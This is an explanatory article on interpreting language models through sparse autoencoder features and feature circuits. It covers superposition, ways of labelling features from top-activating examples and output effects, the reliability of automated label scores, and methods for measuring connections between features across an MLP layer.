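# Interpreting sparse feature circuits in language models from top-activating examples

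## Features, MLP layers and circuits in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible continuation. Its developers can inspect every number inside it, but they can't tell from the numbers alone why a given text leads to a given prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is a field that tries to explain this by dividing a network into parts and working out what each part contributes. In one widely used approach, researchers divide the model's internal activity into *features*, units that are each active on only a small share of text. They measure how strongly some features influence others, and interpret each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. A *feature circuit* is a group of connected features that accounts for some behaviour of the model.

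### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words but can be smaller than a single character. In the small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the Arabic letter ث is two tokens.

For each token the model looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means that the stream then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. If x is the stream at one position, a block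 does the following:

x_mid = x + attention output

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last block, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer works on each position separately. (Some models, including the Pythia family that many of the experiments below use, run the two layers of a block side by side on the same input.)

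For models of the GPT-2 type, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, write the MLP layer as

y = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the layer's input at one position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors. The function φ acts on each number separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of φ(W₁x + b₁) is the activation of one neuron. A neuron's row in W₁ determines which inputs activate it. The neuron then adds its column in W₂, multiplied by its activation, to the output.

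An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, so even small models have many neurons. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Most recent models use a gated MLP layer, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two values computed separately from the input.

The function φ makes MLP layers difficult to analyse because the effect of a given change in the input on the output depends on which neurons the rest of the input has already switched on. Without φ, the two matrices would merge into one, and the change would have the same effect for every token.

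### Why single neurons are hard to label

An MLP layer is hard to explain by labeling its neurons one at a time, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons' activations are also seldom zero, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, so a full account of even one token would have to include most of the neurons.

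Conversely, a model may handle a kind of text for which it has no dedicated neuron. When Bricken and colleagues searched their model's 512 neurons for any with Arabic script among its top 20 examples, they found one, and only one of its 20 examples was Arabic. Looking only at individual neurons would therefore have missed a direction in the same layer, a weighted combination of neurons, that is active mainly on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this direction is active. In that combination, 27 neurons have a weight of at least 0.1 in absolute value.

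The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A later step can read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If the features are independent and each occurs with probability p, both are present with probability p², which for p = 1% is one case in ten thousand. Sharing therefore causes few errors when features are rare.

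Superposition is not the only route to polysemantic neurons, however. Shi and colleagues note that two features can lie at right angles, with no overlap at all, and still produce two polysemantic neurons if their directions sit at 45 degrees to the neurons' own axes. Training itself can also favour ambiguity. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token:

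- If the neuron fires in one context only, the model predicts that token correctly and must guess among three in the other cases. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The second arrangement has the lower loss, so training favours the neuron that is harder to label. Because of this argument and failed attempts to train models with clean neurons, Bricken and colleagues left the model unchanged and decomposed its activity afterwards.

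### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. They pick a place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer or the input of an MLP layer, and record the vector x that occurs there on a great many tokens. The encoder turns x into feature activations f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

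f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

The vector f is much longer than x. In the run that they examined most closely, Bricken and colleagues expanded 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Each feature has two vectors of its own: a row of W_enc, which determines when the feature is active, and a column of W_dec, which is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Training minimises the loss

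L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations, which are never negative, and it pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the second term with a fixed rule, TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets all others to zero:

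f = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

With k = 2, the values 0.3, 2.1, 0.9 and 1.7 become 0, 2.1, 0 and 1.7. The loss is then just ‖x − x̂‖². The older penalty shrinks every activation, including those that should be large, whereas TopK keeps the k largest at full size. It also lets researchers set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. However, every token gets the same number of features, regardless of how much there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) presents a variant in which the number varies, with one active feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

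Neither loss includes a term for interpretability, so whether people can understand the resulting features has to be tested. The results are fairly encouraging. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, inspected 50 random SAE features from a model with 410 million parameters. They saw a clear pattern in the top-activating examples for 38 features, a possible pattern for 8 and none for 4.

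The reconstruction is also incomplete. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted only as well as they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The features therefore miss a good deal of what the model does at that layer.

### What a feature circuit is

A circuit is a small part of a network's computation responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph, in which the nodes are units of the network and the edges are influences of one unit on another. In a feature circuit, the nodes are features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) adds a node for each SAE's reconstruction error, so that the graph includes what the features miss. It treats the same feature at two token positions as two nodes.

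Their main test was subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", a model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. The researchers set every node outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The circuit's performance depended partly on the error nodes, and removing those for the residual stream reduced it severely.

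More recent work has weakened the comparison with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies took their "neurons" from the output of the MLP layer (y in the formula above), not from its hidden layer, where φ acts on each neuron separately. On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. With a better method of scoring each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, similar to the number of SAE features needed.

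Small circuits alone are therefore no longer a reason to prefer features. The remaining argument is that features are easier to label. Marks and colleagues found that crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, but the neurons were the kind that Arora and colleagues object to. The Arabic example from Bricken and colleagues is better evidence because it concerns real hidden neurons, though in a model with a single layer.

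### Two separate questions

Explaining how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects requires knowing what its features mean and how they influence one another, not just which ones are active on a sentence. For example, one feature might respond to plural subjects and drive another that makes plural verbs more likely. The evidence for what each feature means comes largely from text, while the evidence that the first drives the second comes from derivatives, weights or interventions.

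Whether two features have related labels is a separate question from whether one influences the other. Two features with closely related labels may have no effect on each other, because both simply respond to the same word. A strong measured influence may also connect two features whose labels have nothing obvious in common.

An SAE is trained to make the activity of features sparse, but not the influences between them. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, each with 32,000 features of which 32 are active on any token. An input feature corresponds to a direction in x, and W₁ converts that direction into changes in thousands of neurons. Each neuron applies φ to the sum of its inputs. W₂ and the second encoder then add up the results to give the activation of an output feature. Neither SAE is trained to make this total effect zero for most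 pairs of features, so in general every active input feature has some influence on every active output feature, which makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 connections on a single token.

Farnik and colleagues use computer code to illustrate the difficulty. A programmer can reason about a function with 5 arguments, but reasoning about one with 32,000 is close to hopeless, even if the arguments have clear names. Only 32 of the arguments are nonzero on any one token, but which 32 changes from token to token, so a general description of what the output feature computes would have to cover all 32,000.

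The numbers grow further across a whole model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found about a hundred active features at each token position, but the graphs for even short prompts could contain millions of edges. One remedy is to train for sparse connections as well as sparse features. Farnik and colleagues do this by penalizing the Jacobian, the table of rates at which output features change with input features. A more radical option is to make the language model itself sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero. The circuits in these models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss, and one that closes a quotation with the matching mark needed only 12 nodes and 9 edges.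 But such models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers do not expect them to match the most capable systems.

### The steps of the procedure

For an ordinary model, then, researchers have to find the features and select the connections that matter. Studies vary in the details, but the work generally proceeds as follows:

1. Learn the features. Researchers train SAEs at chosen places in the model, or transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.
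2. Measure the connections. They estimate how strongly each earlier feature influences each later one, or the model's output, and discard the weak influences. This reduces many thousands of features to a number that a person could read about.
3. Collect examples. They run the model on a large body of text and save the passages on which each remaining feature is most active.
4. Label. A person or another language model reads the passages and writes a short description of each feature. For a connected pair, the reader also looks for a reason why the first feature would affect the second.
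5. Test. Researchers change a feature inside the model, for example by setting it to zero, and check whether later features and the output change as the labels and connections predict.

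## Labelling a feature from its top-activating examples

To find a feature's top-activating examples, researchers record its activation on every token of a large collection of text, rank the passages by the highest activation in each, and keep those at the top. A typical display shades each token by its activation, so the reader can see where the feature fires and how strongly. The reader looks for what the shaded tokens have in common and, if that isn't enough, what the surrounding text has in common. The label is a short phrase that describes these shared properties. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature that fires in passages containing "will return to", "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression", and its label describes words for a return or reversal.

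### Choosing and displaying the examples

The corpus has to contain text on which the feature fires, and some features fire very rarely. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Google's Gemma 2 9B in stretches of 256 tokens, using SAEs with 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of a layer's features never fired. This share fell to 5% with stretches of 1,024 tokens, and to 1% with a corpus closer to the SAEs' training data. A feature that seems dead may therefore fire on other text. Among features that did fire, the choice of corpus had little effect on the labels' average quality.

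Passages are usually short, mainly because longer ones mean either fewer examples or more text to read. Paulo and colleagues used passages of 32 tokens and found that moderate changes in length hardly affected the results. But a 32-token passage is too short to show that a feature depends on something several paragraphs earlier, and the researchers expected their method to describe such features poorly.

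The number of examples varies between studies. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used the top five sentences for each feature. Paulo and colleagues showed 40 passages and found that additional examples improved labels slightly.

A more consequential choice is whether to show only the top examples or a sample from all levels of activation. Paulo and colleagues give two cases that point in opposite directions. (The scores come from a test described below, in which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

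- The top examples of one feature concern buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A label with that meaning scored 0.74. Examples from the whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and a label that mentioned them scored 0.93.
- The top examples of another feature are about food, often leftovers, and a label to that effect scored 0.89. With examples from the whole range the pattern disappeared. The resulting label, about tokens near prepositions and articles, scored 0.54.

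On average, labels from top examples did worse because they described the strongest passages accurately but were too narrow for the weaker ones. This matters for circuits, since a feature's activation on the prompt under study may be well below its maximum. Several later studies therefore use passages from different activation levels. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show 20 passages, five from each quarter of the activation range. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) divide the range into 20 bands and draw 100 passages, weighting the sample towards the rare, strong activations without excluding the rest.

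Researchers can also list the output tokens that a feature promotes. If v is the direction that the feature adds to the residual stream, they treat v as though it were the final state of the stream and convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step just before it. The highest entries of w correspond to the tokens the feature makes more likely, and the lowest to those it suppresses. The calculation takes one matrix multiplication and needs no corpus. But it ignores what later layers do with the feature, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found it less informative in early layers.

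Finally, it seems better to read the passages before any existing label. Of the three experts in the study by Kim and colleagues, one read machine-written descriptions first and later reversed three judgements as a result. The other two formed their own hypotheses from the examples and showed no such effect. Three experts are very little evidence, but reading the passages first takes no extra work.

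### What human readers find

Dunefsky and colleagues blindly compared 50 SAE features with 50 random transcoder features, all from layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The SAE worked on the MLP layer's input, so both sets of features read from the same vector. The researchers collected the top-activating examples from a web corpus, shuffled the 100 features, and recorded whether they saw a pattern for each one before looking up which features came from the SAE and which from the transcoder.

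| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pattern | 41 | 38 |
| Possible pattern | 8 | 8 |
| No pattern | 1 | 4 |
| Clear pattern, but only a single token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |

The difference between 41 and 38 is too small to mean much in samples of 50. The last row is more interesting, because subtracting it leaves 35 transcoder features and 22 SAE features with a clear pattern that seemed to involve more than one particular token. A label adds most to a simple list of tokens for these features.

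About four-fifths of the features thus looked interpretable, but the test was lenient because the readers saw only top examples and did not have to write a label that would hold for other passages. Kim and colleagues used a harder test. For 16,384 features of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, experts judged whether labels from three language models matched the pattern in examples from all activation levels. They judged the labels adequate for 45% to 51% of the features. The most common failure, at 43% to 46% of all features, was that the examples showed no coherent pattern.

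These percentages are rough. Each expert gave a final verdict on only about 100 features by hand. A classifier extended the verdicts to the rest, and agreement was poor when the researchers checked a sample. The two studies also used different models. Still, part of the gap between four-fifths and one-half probably comes from the weaker examples, which are harder to cover with one description.

### Automatic labelling

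People can read a few hundred features, while a single SAE may have hundreds of thousands. In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the task to GPT-4. Their method has three steps:

1. An explainer model reads passages together with the activation on each token and writes a label.
2. A second model, the simulator, receives only the label and some text, and predicts the activation on each token.
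3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

OpenAI published GPT-4's labels, with scores, for all 307,200 MLP neurons of a GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 labels, or about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's labels were also worse than those written by people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates even among the labels with the highest confidence. Polysemantic neurons are hard to describe briefly, so these results reflect the difficulty of the neurons as much as the quality of the labelling.

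SAE features suit the method better, and Paulo and colleagues adapted it to them. EleutherAI, the research group behind the newer pipeline, describes the original prompt as a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by its activation. The newer prompt shows each passage as running text, with the active tokens in double angle brackets and their activations listed underneath. With this format, labels written by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored about as well as those written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person.

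They also changed the test. An SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so most of what a label has to predict is whether the feature fires at all. Two simpler scores ask just that:

- In *detection*, a scorer model reads the label and five passages, and answers yes or no for each: does this passage activate the feature?
- In *fuzzing*, the passages have some tokens marked, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens fit the label.

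Detection and fuzzing both cost much less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama costs $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 and $18,700 for two forms of simulation.

### A detection score in numbers

In the instructions for their scorer, Paulo and colleagues use a sample label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The five passages mention a tight end, the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, a defensive end, rules on which videos can carry advertisements, and a line-up with a tackle and a guard. Suppose the scorer answers yes, no, no, no, yes, and the feature fires on the first, third and fifth passages. The scorer is wrong only about the defensive end passage, so the score on this set is 4/5 = 0.8.

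A full test in their study used 100 passages on which the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it does not. Suppose the scorer accepts 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. It has classified 80 + 90 = 170 of the 200 passages correctly, for a score of 0.85. A label so broad that it fits every passage would score 0.5, because the scorer would accept all 200.

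The median detection score for the SAE features of Gemma 2 9B was 0.74, so the scorer misjudged about one passage in four. Labels assigned at random scored 0.51, and labels for an SAE with random weights scored 0.54. The typical label therefore helps predict when its feature fires, but it omits a good deal.

A label can have a good detection score and still be far too broad, because the equal groups make the test easier than the way people use labels. In the example, the scorer wrongly accepted 10% of the passages without the feature. If the feature fires in one of every thousand ordinary passages, it fires in 100 out of 100,000. The same scorer would accept 80 of those 100 passages and 9,990 of the other 99,900, so the feature would fire in fewer than 1% of the passages that fit the label.

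Random passages are also easy to reject. As Paulo and colleagues point out, such passages seldom contain the token on which the feature fires, so the test doesn't show whether the feature responds to that token everywhere or only in a certain context. They suggest using passages that activate similar features instead.

Detection and fuzzing can give very different scores for the same label, and comparing them shows which part of the label needs work. One feature's label described verbs that link a subject to additional information, and the passages included "this is needed because". The label scored 0.90 in fuzzing, because the marked tokens were such verbs, but 0.43 in detection, because many other sentences also contain them. It was right about the token but too vague about the context.

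### How stable the scores are

Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. However, agreement on one set of ratings does not guarantee that a feature would get the same score again. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on about 250 features each from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one thing at a time: the corpus, the random draw of examples from it, the explainer model, or the wording of the label. For each change they computed

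ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The first variance measures lasting differences between features, and the second measures how much the same feature's score varies across conditions. Values above 0.75 count as good and values below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed | Detection (Pythia / Apertus) | Fuzzing (Pythia / Apertus) |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
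| Explainer model | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Detection scores were stable when only the explainer or the wording changed, but fuzzing scores were not, even though a paraphrase should make no difference. Drawing new examples from the same corpus changed how the features ranked under either score. The ten features with the best detection scores in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another. Some sensitivity to the corpus is legitimate, because a feature for programming code will look different on Wikipedia, but that doesn't explain these changes, since the draws came from the same corpus.

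Averages were much steadier, with the mean detection score on Pythia-160M staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora. The scores can therefore describe a population of features reasonably well while giving little information about any one of them. This is a problem for circuit work, where an explanation may rest on a few dozen particular features. The instability may be partly due to corpus size, since each corpus in this study had only 320,000 tokens, compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used. A larger corpus would contain more and stronger examples of rare features.

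### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

A label from top-activating examples describes when a feature fires, which need not match what it does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and promotes tokens related to war. Only the inputs and the promoted tokens together suggest that its role is to make the model more likely to produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

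The researchers compared the standard label with two labels based on output. VocabProj takes the tokens with the highest and lowest entries in the vector w above. TokenChange sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random passages, and takes the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini then turns each list of tokens into a description.

The researchers then tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model being studied continued prompts like "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so it had a one-in-three chance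 of guessing right.

Labels from top examples did better on the input test than labels from VocabProj or TokenChange, but usually worse on the output test. For residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, they passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Combining all three kinds of evidence gave better results on both tests than any single kind, except that a more elaborate input-based method remained best on the input test for neurons. The effects of MLP features were harder to describe with every method, and the best results were only 45% to 50%, perhaps because a single MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually.

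The researchers read and compared the input and output labels for 100 features, considering only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, as with the trade-war feature. For another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for the remaining 13% the labels had no clear relation. So for more than half of these features, the output tokens added something that the top examples alone did not show.

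Paulo and colleagues found a more extreme case in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B. Amplifying one feature makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple description, except that such a word might come next. They also found a slight negative correlation between how well one label predicted a feature's activations and how well a separate label predicted its effects. Some features whose activations are hard to predict from a label may therefore be easy to explain by their effects. Intervention tests such as amplification have their own problems, however.

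### Labels from weights and circuits

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use no corpus to label features that respond to particular tokens. Their method, WeightLens, works on transcoders. It multiplies a feature's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings, which shows how strongly each token would activate the feature directly, and keeps only the tokens with extreme values. It then adds tokens from the descriptions of earlier features that connect unusually strongly to this one. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model, discards those that do not activate the feature, and uses the rest as the label.

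WeightLens produced a label for 59% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma, text that a language model wrote from these labels activated the features at least as reliably as text it wrote from top-example labels. But the features also fired more often on text that the WeightLens labels did not cover. These labels are lists of tokens, which cannot describe context. Where WeightLens found no label, the labels from top examples tended to be poor, so current labelling is weakest on the features that most need a reader's judgement.

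For those features the researchers propose a second method, CircuitLens. The shaded display shows which token a feature fires on, but not which earlier tokens made it fire. CircuitLens calculates how much each earlier token contributed through the attention layers and hides the tokens that didn't contribute. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires on a variety of things with no evident theme. With only the contributing tokens visible, the passages showed words like "the", "this", "former" and "latter", or an explicit earlier mention. The feature seems to respond to things that the text has already introduced.

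CircuitLens also groups passages in which the same earlier features and attention heads contributed to the feature's activation, and has a language model describe each group before merging the descriptions. Features in the first layer had 1.05 groups on average, while those in layer 7 had 4.5. A single list of top examples therefore seems often to mix passages that activate the feature in different ways, although some groups may be variants of one pattern. Labels produced from the groups were less often extremely vague, but they still depended on the corpus, and a larger corpus gave better results.

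### Revising labels and writing new examples

All the methods described so far produce a label in one pass. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that tests and revises its label. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, measures the activations, and changes the hypothesis where it failed. In one case, the initial label referred to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and all four revisions added that the text was informal French. When quite different hypotheses do equally well, the system reports that the feature is polysemantic instead of choosing one.

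A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, up to four revisions competed with each original, and if five equally good labels were ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The individual cases are better evidence that revision helps, because they show what the first label missed.

Such a system needs text that the corpus may not contain, and other researchers have also written their own examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that had never fired on a reference corpus. They composed prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses, and from descriptions of those tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. In most successful cases, a single token after the beginning-of-sequence token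 was enough.

Activation inversion takes this further by training a language model to write the examples. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, started from a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B. The copy receives a direction v and writes a text x. Its reward during training is

s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x))

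where h_t(x) is the original model's residual stream at token t of the text. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so the copy learns to write text that contains at least one token with an activation close to v. Anyone can check a result by running the text through the original model, which is not possible with a description in words.

The researchers tested the method on 512 SAE features held out from training. With eight attempts per feature, at least one generated text activated the feature in 89% of cases, and in 31% of cases a text activated it more strongly than any passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens. But labels based on these texts were worse than labels based on corpus passages. A scorer given the label accepted only 38% of new passages that activate the feature, compared with 71% for labels from corpus passages. The generated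 texts were too similar to one another, and the labels were accurate but narrow, much like labels from top examples alone. Most of the method's failures were on rare features and on features that depend on position, such as places in lists and tables. It therefore helps little with the features for which a corpus search also finds few examples.

### Describing an activation directly

The most recent alternative skips features altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models at Anthropic to work as a pair. The first, the verbalizer, receives a residual-stream vector h and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The setup resembles an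 SAE, with text in place of the list of active features. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is the mean over many tokens. Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbalizer's descriptions are easier to read than a list of labelled features, and editing them can change the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbalizer's description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. However, each description covers a whole vector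 at one position. It doesn't divide the vector into units whose connections could be measured, so it can't replace the labels in a feature circuit.

It is also unclear how much of each description to believe. The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They stay readable largely because both models learn from Claude-written summaries of text snippets before the main training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often got the general theme right but invented the details.

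*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters asked Claude for false statements about each snippet instead of a fair summary, then trained the pair as usual. After training, 99.3% of the verbalizer's claims were implausible, yet the FVE was 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normally trained pair. Training to reconstruct also reduced the normal pair's share of plausible claims, from 21% to 7.6%. Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64% of claims about themes plausible but only 24% of claims about details. False text can probably work so well partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly. A pair trained on only the final paragraph, which concerns that token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

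## Measuring connections between features across one MLP layer

One SAE on an MLP layer's input x and another on its output y give two short lists of active features for each token. The task is to find which input features drive a given output feature. One way is to record both lists on many tokens and look for a formula that predicts the second from the first. Another is to calculate the influence from the weights of the model and the two SAEs.

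### Predicting output features by regression

Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman (2023), in *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*, tried the first approach on Pythia-70M. They trained a matrix W so that

t ≈ W s

Here s is the list of input activations at one token position, and t is the list of output activations. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them towards zero. If a row of W has only three sizeable weights, the corresponding output feature is roughly a weighted sum of three input features, so a reader only has to look at those three.

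An MLP layer is not a linear function, so a linear model could have predicted its output features poorly. To check this, the researchers trained a small MLP to make the same prediction before adding the penalty, and compared its error with the linear model's for each output feature. They counted a feature as nearly linear if the MLP reduced the error by less than 0.001, after adjusting for the size of the activations in each layer. In layer 1, 78% of the features were nearly linear, and in layers 2 to 5 the shares were 96%, 97%, 98% and 99.1%.

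The researchers acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and a different one would give different percentages. Many of the worst exceptions were very strong features that fire on the first tokens of a text and on its first full stop or line break. In layer 5, the MLP's advantage was 1.56 for one feature and 0.012 for the next, so a single feature probably explains why the linear model did so much worse on average in that layer. Readers of *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* also asked how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the linear predictions, and whether the errors were measured on text held out from training. Both answers would help show how much of the layer's computation the linear formula captures.

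A more basic problem is that regression finds correlations, as the researchers point out. Suppose input features a and c are nearly always active together, but only a affects the output feature. The regression can predict the output equally well from either. If c has larger activations, the penalty even favours c, because c needs a smaller weight.

An accurate formula can leave out much of what a layer uses. In the post, the researchers ran the same regression on attention layers, using only the features at the current position. Many output features were still easy to predict, even though the purpose of attention is to bring in information from other positions.

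In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply sparse regression to models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activations in one forward pass and needs no derivatives or interventions. On a benchmark of 16 synthetic tasks and one real task, it recovered circuits about as accurately as the best methods based on interventions, with much less computation. But this test used the outputs of attention and MLP layers as the parts of the circuit, and for SAE features the evidence is a case study and a practical application. The researchers present the regression as a quick way to map which parts depend on which, and do not claim that its weights equal the causal effects.

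### Differentiating through the layer

Farnik and colleagues use the model's own computation instead of fitting a new formula. They combine the MLP layer with parts of the two SAEs into one function from input features to output features:

t = F(s) = e_y(MLP(d_x(τ_k(s))))

From the inside out, the function works as follows:

1. τ_k keeps the k largest input activations and sets the others to zero.
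2. d_x, the decoder of the input SAE, turns them into an approximation x̂ of the layer's input.
3. The MLP layer computes its output from x̂.
4. e_y, the encoder of the output SAE, turns this output into feature activations and again keeps only the k largest.

The Jacobian is the table of all the slopes of this function:

J_ij = ∂t_i / ∂s_j

If J_ij is 0.4, raising input feature j by 0.01 raises output feature i by 0.004. For an MLP layer of the GPT-2 type, the chain rule gives each element as a sum over neurons. When both features are active,

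J_ij = Σ_ℓ A_iℓ · φ′(z_ℓ) · B_ℓj

where A = W_enc,y W₂, B = W₁ W_dec,x and z is the vector of the neurons' inputs. B_ℓj is the strength with which input feature j drives neuron ℓ, and A_iℓ is the strength with which that neuron drives output feature i. Both are products of fixed weights, so they are the same on every token. Only φ′(z_ℓ), the neuron's own slope, changes. With ReLU it is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so J_ij adds up the paths through whichever neurons are on. (Pythia uses a smoother function with the same general shape.) Paths can also cancel. If one neuron contributes 0.5 and another −0.5, the element is zero even though the input feature affects both neurons.

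With 32,000 features on each side, the full table has about a billion elements per token, or a trillion for a training batch of 1,000 tokens. But only the k × k elements between active features can be nonzero, about a million times fewer when k = 32. Farnik and colleagues' formula computes these elements with three matrix multiplications and a few simpler operations, whereas standard software would need k separate backward passes through the layer.

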